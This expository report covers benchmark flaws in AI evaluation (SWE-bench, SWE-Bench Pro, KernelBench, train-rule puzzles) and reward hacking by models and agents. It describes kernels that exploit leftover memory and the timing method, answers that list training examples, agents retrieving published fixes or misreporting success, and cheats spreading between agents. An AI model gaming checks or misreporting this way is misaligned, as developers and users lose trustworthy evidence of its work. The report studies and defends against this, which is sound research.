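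Forecasts this accurate can help decide which experiments to run first, but they are wrong too often to replace the experiments. They only compare two ideas, and both may be useless. Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward for training models to generate ideas. They checked that adding the names of famous laboratories to the weaker idea did not sway its predictions, and found only a slight preference for longer descriptions. A model trained against the system might still find other weaknesses.

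Another option is a *pilot*, a small version of the real trial. Its accuracy depends partly on its size. Suppose an existing prompt answers 60% of questions correctly and a new one answers 65%. If a team tests each prompt on its own random sample of 50 questions, the new prompt will score higher about 66% of the time, which is no better than a good forecast. With 500 questions each, it will score higher about 95% of the time.

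Running many small pilots and keeping the winner also tends to overstate how good the winner is. If a team tries 20 new prompts on 50 questions each, and all of them have the same true accuracy as the old prompt, 60%, the best will score about 73% on average. Testing the winner again on new questions would reveal this with little extra work.

A larger sample does not help if the pilot leaves out the part that matters. One of the model's ideas in the execution study had language models play roles from different cultures, with native speakers rating the results. A reviewer of the proposal thought those ratings could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried out the idea used a model judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the outputs had really improved.

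## Bug fixes that pass the tests but would not be merged

Software is much easier to test than a research idea because a computer can run the tests without an expert. Developers therefore use projects' own tests to measure how well AI systems fix real bugs. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 with the team behind SWE-bench, an earlier and larger set.

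### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

Each of the 500 tasks comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Somebody had reported a problem, called an *issue*, and a developer had proposed a fix in a *pull request*, a set of changes to the project's *repository* (its store of code). The project's maintainers then *merged* the fix, which means they accepted it into the main code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark turns this history into a test:

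1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix.
2. It edits the code. Its edits together form a *patch*.
3. The grader runs tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed afterwards. They must now pass, as a sign that the patch solves the issue.
4. The grader also runs tests that passed both before and after the developer's fix. They must still pass, as a sign that the patch has not broken anything else.

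The system can't see the tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass. To make the benchmark fair, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the earlier set, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the remaining tasks in under an hour.

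Developers wrote these tests to check one fix they already had. The same tests can pass a broken patch or fail a working one when used to grade other people's fixes.

### A patch that only hides the error

SymPy, one of the 12 projects, is a library for algebra. Its `Point2D` function creates a point from two coordinates and should refuse imaginary ones. A user reported that it refused the ordinary point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compare the developers' fix with a patch from an AI tool called CodeStory. In simplified form, the original code and the two changed versions are:

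```python
# Original code
for c in coordinates:
    if im(c):
        refuse_point()

# CodeStory's patch
for c in coordinates:
    if evaluate and im(c):
        refuse_point()

# Developers' fix
for c in coordinates:
    if im(c).is_zero is False:
        refuse_point()
```

The function `im` gives the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it always returns something that Python treats as true, so the original code treats every number as having an imaginary part. The developers' fix tests whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check for an imaginary part whenever evaluation is off.

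| Point, with evaluation off | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Refuses it (wrong) | Creates it | Creates it |
| (i, 1) | Refuses it | Creates it (wrong) | Refuses it |

The patch passed because no test in the benchmark covered the second row. A reader could miss the fault too, since spotting it requires knowing how `im` behaves elsewhere in the library.

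To find such cases, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare each patch with the developers' fix and write tests that one would pass and the other fail. They examined 877 passing patches from three AI tools and found that 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question.

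The team found some errors more easily by running all of the project's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, and 7.8% of the passing patches failed the full set. Combining both methods, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. The true share could well be higher, because they counted none of the undecided patches as wrong.

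A more aggressive search found more errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. On one task, 25 patches failed to convert a database password to text, the form the operating system requires. The original test missed this error because it used only a password that was already text.

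On 53 of the 500 tasks, some of these new tests were unfair because they required details specific to the developers' fix, and Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure counts tasks, so it does not show what share of correct patches the new tests would reject.

### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers also care about things that tests do not measure, such as whether other developers can understand the code and change it later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches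 for 95 tasks, written by five models ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style. METR removed leftover debugging files from the models' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

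METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which maintainers had once merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close. A rejection can therefore reflect one maintainer's preferences, or standards that have changed since the original merge, and some acceptable AI patches must have been rejected for the same reasons.

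METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. Suppose half of a model's patches are as good as the human ones and the rest are bad. If maintainers accept 68% of the good patches and none of the bad ones, they will merge 34% of the total. Dividing 34% by 0.68 recovers the true 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers accept good patches from models at the same rate as good patches from people.

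The comparison with the tests counts any patch that failed them as rejected. METR reports an average gap between the tests and the maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The averages in the table are calculated from these gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Merged by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
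| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

By these averages, maintainers merged about 39 of every 100 patches that passed the tests. If they had accepted every good patch, they would have merged about 58. METR describes roughly half of the passing patches as unfit to merge.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. With only 47 of those patches, the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, a large difference even at the low end.

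### Broken patches and badly written ones

The maintainers recorded a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches did not solve the issue or contained bugs, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Patches rejected for these reasons do not work. SymPy's users, for example, could run into the fault in CodeStory's patch. The maintainers rejected the remaining patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. These patches may work for users but make the next change harder for developers. METR's result therefore does not show that half of passing patches are broken.

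The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more that were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

More tests could catch many of the broken patches but would do little about quality problems. Those may be easier for models to fix, though, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of them. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after comments. The human patches had already gone through that process.

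The review also lacked the automatic tests and style checks that projects usually run on every pull request. METR could not run them on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. Because the issues were old, the maintainers might have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the 68% and make the adjusted gap look larger. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the study does not show how often maintainers would merge patches from current models.

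The choice of grader also affects estimates of how long a task AI can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark contains few long tasks, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the figure.

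### Tests that reject working fixes

The same benchmark also rejects good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

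In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too *narrow*, meaning they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

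In another 18.8%, the tests were too *wide*, meaning they checked behaviour nobody had asked for. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

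The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled on them. This share amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the unaudited problems. Brand and Denain had estimated a total of 5% to 10% in 2025, after inspecting 40 problems that none of the top five systems had solved.

METR found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue. The sample was small and not random. An unfair test also makes no difference when a patch is wrong anyway, so a benchmark can have many unfair tests but few wrongly rejected patches, especially when the models are weak. As models improve, a larger share of their failures will come from unfair tests.

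### How memory can beat an unfair test

An honest solver is unlikely to guess a function name that appears only in the tests, but the name may be in a model's training data. The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. Researchers use the term *contamination* when training data include a benchmark's problems or answers.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it added the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

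OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the benchmark's answers and had it question three other models to see what they had memorized. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code verbatim. For the strongest examples, OpenAI checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

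Contamination and unfair tests together can distort a comparison between models. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks have tests that nobody could satisfy from the description alone, and two equally skilled models each solve 90% of the other 420. A model that has memorized none of the fixes solves 378 tasks and scores 75.6%. If the other model has memorized the fixes for half of the 80, it solves 418 and scores 83.6%, an 8-point lead that comes entirely from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

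### SWE-Bench Pro and its repairs

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks involve larger changes in several programming languages. To make the tests fair, each task description includes a list of requirements written by people.

The day after this recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common problem was *weak* tests, which leave much of the requested behaviour unchecked. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another task, the developers had accidentally made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of" and corrected it later. The benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction, so a correct implementation of the operator would fail.

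Other audits found errors in both directions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve checked patches for 30 random tasks and found that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. A model judged which patches were correct, so these rates include its errors. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

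Scale AI published a revised version in October. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| The grading setup decides the score regardless of the patch | 247 |
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 |
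| The instructions give away details of the solution or tests | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

One task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions led systems to write scanners that reported "Sample.app" when they could not read an application's name, but the test expected "Sample". After the team added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they compared solved the task, which none had solved before. To confirm that such repairs to the instructions were sufficient, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new instructions, and the team kept the repair only if that fix passed.

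The best system, Claude Opus 5, passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that many earlier failures came from the benchmark, but some of the passing patches may still be incorrect. Dan and colleagues mostly removed tasks whose tests they found insufficient and added almost no new tests, so weak tests they did not notice may remain. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original version, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

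These flaws can also affect training, because developers reward coding systems for passing the tests in similar collections of issues. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit in which two AI systems examined 2,265 tasks in one such collection, SWE-Gym, and judged that the tests for 1,091 of them (48%) would reject a correct fix. Each of these verdicts required a specific alternative fix that the tests actually rejected. On such a task, a model can get no reward for a correct fix, while a patch that happens to match the hidden details gets the full reward.

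### What a pass is worth

Passing the tests is good evidence that a patch works in the cases tested, and weaker evidence that it works in general. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, and Yu and colleagues rejected about 20% using stronger tests. By METR's adjusted averages, about 42% were unfit to merge. The three studies covered different systems and tasks, so subtracting one figure from another would not give the share of patches that work but are badly written.

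A pass rate is also a poor way to choose between systems with similar scores, because stronger tests changed the order of the leading systems. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of tasks.

Maintainers are stricter graders than the tests because they can reject a patch for any fault they notice, including faults in code that passes every test. But they are less consistent. All the original human patches pass the tests, yet the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of those they reviewed. Under the assumptions behind METR's adjustment, maintainers reject about 61 of every 100 passing patches from the models, and about 19 of those 61 are as good as the human patches. Averages over hundreds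 of patches can correct for such rejections, but the author of a single rejected patch can't tell whether it was one of the 19. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study also can't show how often two maintainers would agree.

Outside a blind experiment, reviewers may judge the author as well as the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers and found them less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones when both had passed the same automated checks. For changes that tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed pull requests only because the code looked AI-generated, and that most of the closures it examined came with no comment. The share of AI-written patches that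 real projects merge therefore partly reflects maintainers' attitudes to AI, which METR's blinding was designed to exclude.

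## Programs that score well by exploiting the test or the timer

A faulty patch can pass an incomplete test by luck. A system that tries thousands of programs and keeps the best-scoring ones, or trains on the scores, can also find programs that pass because of how the test works. An early public case involved *kernels*, small programs that each run one calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor (GPU).

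Most AI developers use ready-made kernels from the PyTorch library. To grade a new kernel, an evaluator runs it and PyTorch's version on the same inputs and checks that the results agree. The score is the *speedup*, PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's.

### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025, the startup Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which wrote kernels with language models and improved them with an evolutionary search. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Users on X soon tested the claim. One measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

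The flaw involved reused memory. An evaluator has to compute the correct answer to check the kernel's against it. If the memory given to the kernel for its output still holds that answer, the kernel can skip the calculation, return the leftover numbers, and appear both correct and extremely fast.

Sakana AI issued a correction on 22 February, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company credited a reader known as main_horse with spotting the problem and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. This can happen without anyone intending it. Skipping a calculation is faster than doing it, so a search that selects for speed will favor a kernel that skips the work once one passes the check.

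### Harder tests for kernels

Later benchmarks closed some of these gaps, but models found others. KernelBench, a standard set of 250 kernel problems, drew its test inputs at random between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation in AI models, replaces every negative number with zero, so it leaves those inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that simply returned its input whenever the input had the same shape as the test's. The kernel passed with a 374x speedup.

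*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kernel and a set of hidden tests that catch it. The tests rerun each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and reject it if any result is wrong. The input shapes stay the same because engineers legitimately tailor kernels to a known shape.

A single cheat can noticeably inflate an average. The benchmark uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the speedups for n problems and takes the nth root. If 99 kernels run at PyTorch's speed and one has a reported speedup of 374, the mean is 374 to the power 1/100, or about 1.06, so the set appears about 6% faster than PyTorch.

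With the hidden tests and a fairer baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. Most of the fall came from the fairer baseline, though someone who saw only the total could wrongly attribute it to cheating. The original evaluation ran PyTorch without a widely available setting that speeds up matrix multiplication but slightly reduces precision. On problems that chain several operations, turning it on cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. On single operations, where shortcuts like the ReLU kernel are easier, the hidden tests alone cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

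Varying the test inputs does not help if the flaw is in the timing. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) shows how a kernel can exploit a GPU's ability to process several queues of tasks at once, by placing its work in a second queue while the timer waits only for the main one. The timer then records little more than the time taken to launch the work, and the correct result is ready by the time the correctness check runs. The benchmark therefore installs each kernel in the software that serves real AI models, and measures response times and accuracy from separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

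NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the kernel in a similar way. It also fixes the processor's clock speed, clears stored data and scans the code for known tricks. When the researchers ran an agent that repeatedly rewrites kernels to make them faster, checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions as reward hacking. The benchmark scores kernels against a calculated lower limit on the time the hardware needs, which is another safeguard because a kernel that beats a correct limit can't have done all the work.

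Some exploits produce correct results and accurate timings. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that, during training, the model sometimes called PyTorch's own function and passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. The user gets the right answer but not the new kernel they asked for. Testing more inputs would not reveal this, so the team used a model judge and a program that traces which parts of the code do any work.

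### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a much simpler checker. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a short logical rule that explains which go east. The checker applies the answer to those trains and accepts it if every train gets the correct direction. It doesn't compare the answer with a key because many differently worded rules can be right.

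A model can satisfy this checker by listing the trains. To expose such answers, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, keep everything else the same, and check the same answer again.

| Answer | Original: train0 has a red car and goes east, train1 has a blue car and goes west | Renamed: t1 has a red car and goes east, t2 has a blue car and goes west |
|---|---|---|
| "A train goes east if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
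| "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" | Passes | Fails, because it doesn't mention t1 or t2 |

GPT-5 models and Olmo 3 sometimes gave answers that passed the first check and failed the second. Their developers had trained them with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines the reward. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not had this training, never gave such answers. The models together took 40 of these shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on its ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

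Some answers phrased the list as a rule, for example that a train goes east if it carries one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may encourage concealment. But the problem asks for a rule, so the models may only have been following the required format.

The models differ in many ways besides their training, so the team also trained two copies of one model with Olmo 3's method, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed trains opened midway through training and kept growing. When the reward was based on the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

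Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, and that answer would pass the renaming test without explaining anything. Testing the answer on new trains would expose it. All the evidence comes from this one kind of puzzle, so the rates may be very different elsewhere.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

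Training on flawed tests does not always widen the gap. Zhang compared training on the original MBPP tests with training on the extra ones, and the two nearly tied on new tasks. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the analysis before collecting the data. Under the preregistered rule, the original tests would count as no worse if they lowered performance by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the upper bound on the drop was 0.75 points. The bound also stayed within the margin for two other small models, and doubling the length of training did not increase the errors.

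The null result does not mean that the reward was sound, because wrong programs made up nearly half of the rewarded false positives in the first model, and 45% and 63% in the other two.

The two experiments probably had different results because different kinds of error were available. Listing the trains works on every problem, so each reward for it makes the model more likely to do it on the next one. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. Rewarding a mistake about decimal numbers, for example, does little to help a model with a sorting task. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying only how widely a shortcut applies.

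Zhang also found a way to locate weak tests before training that takes little compute. The untrained model writes 16 solutions to each task, and a program counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). A developer who can't repair every task could start with those that have the highest counts. However, the method needs a second, stronger test suite, which the suites most worth auditing often lack.

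### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues, who proved that accepted errors cannot be identified from the training record alone, also show that no repair based on that record alone is guaranteed to work. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only one kind is correct. Making A rarer removes errors if A is wrong, but removes correct answers if A is right. The record looks the same in both cases, so no rule based on it can be safe in both.

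An *audit* reveals whether an accepted answer is actually correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction to each training step. The correction lowers the probability of answers that audits found to be wrong, but leaves out any part of that change that would affect how fast the overall acceptance rate rises. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the probability taken from wrong answers goes to correct ones.

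They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned the full reward. They first showed the model a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the grader would reject, and then trained it for 20 rounds.

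| Training | Correct answers on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Grader's reward only | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With the grader's reward alone, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers. A developer watching only that number would have seen nearly perfect training.

In simpler simulations, the effect of ordinary training depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness still rose. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Auditing accepted answers before training could therefore show whether the problem is urgent.

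Partial auditing succeeded largely because the task had only one shortcut, so the model could learn something about every instance of it from the audited ones. If each error is different, as in Zhang's experiment, auditing a quarter of the answers may do little about the rest. The audits were also always right. *Steering RL training*, which used automatic monitors to catch cheating on coding tasks, reports that less accurate monitors could still reduce cheating but tended to make the model worse at coding. Penalising flagged answers worked better than screening them out, but with a less accurate monitor it also did more harm to coding. In some runs, the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

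### How often current agents cheat

An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and editing files. Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely, partly because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build the best prediction program they could from a table of data. In one task, readings from the same devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data. Each device had its own fixed offset, which an agent could look up from earlier readings. Doing so gave excellent scores on the public test but no advantage on a hidden test with new devices.

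Two model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Half the runs included instructions that warned against such shortcuts, but the average rate fell only from 60.2% without the warning to 54.0% with it. Most of that decrease came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points.

The runs with a warning give the better measure of cheating. Agents in the other runs were told only to improve the public score, and looking up a known device is a sensible method if the program will later serve the same devices. Still, most agents recognised that something was wrong. In runs that both judges called reward hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time.

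Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers newer models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

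| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behavior other than tricking a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself.

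The low rates among the top models show that agents can become more capable without cheating often. These models might still cheat elsewhere, since an agent can only take the shortcuts that a scenario offers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Users rarely create deliberate opportunities to cheat, but they also lack a hidden test that would reveal cheating, so some cases may have escaped notice.

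### Matching the repair to the exploit

In coding benchmarks built from public projects, the correct fix is often online or in the project's stored history, so a model can look it up instead of working it out. Naman Jain of Cursor, a coding tool company, measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A model audited the run records and classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes as having retrieved the fix. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

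About 55 of Claude Opus 4.8's 87 points came from tasks where it retrieved a fix, but its score fell by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, although it may have remembered some fixes from training.

The same leak can affect training. At Poolside, another AI company, a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, traces the jump to project histories left in the test environment.

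A repair that stops one of these exploits can be useless against another.

| Exploit | A repair that catches it | A repair that misses it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel returns its input unchanged | Negative test inputs | Isolated timing: the kernel really is fast |
| Kernel finishes after the timer stops | Timing from a separate process | Hidden inputs: the delayed result is correct |
| Kernel copies PyTorch's result | Reading the code | Randomised inputs: every result is correct |
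| Answer lists the trains by name | Renaming the trains | Rerunning the original check: the list still fits |
| Agent copies the published fix | Removing the history and blocking the web | Hidden tests: the published fix passes them |

Randomised inputs and isolated timing are a sensible first defence because, once built, they take little effort to use and don't require anyone to read the output. But random inputs help only if they cover the cases that matter, and KernelBench's random inputs included no negative numbers. A fixed set of hidden tests also loses value if developers train on its results, because a model can learn what passes without ever seeing the tests. Transformed problems are harder to exploit in this way, but someone has to know which changes should leave a correct answer correct. That is easy when the change is renaming a train, but few people could say in advance how to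 transform a large software project without changing what its code ought to do.

Reading the work covers the widest range of exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A model judge was very effective at catching unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now run a judge over every passing attempt and give cheats zero. This is a strong defence for a finished set of results, but it is riskier as a training reward because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge.

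Developers can also look for loopholes before an agent finds them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. Their method uses one model to attack a task's checker and another to repair it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so researchers can count cheating without relying on a judge.

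When agents work in teams, rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before there were any submissions to see. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. A team that rejects a cheat should therefore also remove it from the shared record.

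## Engineering designs that satisfy the simulation but not the need

Anyone with a computer can run a finished program, but a bridge or a medical implant exists only as a drawing until somebody pays to build it. Engineers therefore check a design in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. *Expert review*: an engineer reads the drawings.
2. *Rule checks*: a program measures the drawing against fixed limits. Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADEngBench*, require walls at least 1 mm thick, for instance, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter.
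3. *Simulation*: a program calculates how the design would behave. The usual method for solid parts, *finite element analysis*, divides the shape into thousands of small pieces and works out how each one deforms under a given load.
4. *Prototype*: a workshop builds the design, and engineers measure what it does.
5. *Field use*: people use it for years, in conditions that no engineer chose.

A simulation runs a model of the design in a model of the world, so a faulty design can pass if either model is wrong or incomplete.

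### A bracket that passes the calculation

Suppose a steel bar sticks out 300 mm from a wall and has to hold 1,000 newtons (N) at its tip, the weight of about 100 kg. The bar is 40 mm wide and 10 mm thick, and it lies flat. Most people would expect it to hold. The stress in the steel is highest at the wall, where it equals

6 × load × length / (width × depth²)

Depth is the bar's thickness in the direction of the load. Mild steel bends permanently at about 250 megapascals (MPa), or 250 N per square millimetre.

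| Position of the bar | Load at the tip | Highest stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1,000 N down | 450 MPa | Bends |
| On edge | 1,000 N down | 112.5 MPa | Holds |
| On edge | 1,000 N down and 400 N sideways | 112.5 + 180 = 292.5 MPa | Bends |

Turning the bar on edge makes it four times as strong against the downward load but leaves it weak sideways, so someone leaning hard against it could bend it. The calculation for the downward load is correct, and a more detailed simulation of that load would confirm it.

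### Benchmarks graded by simulation

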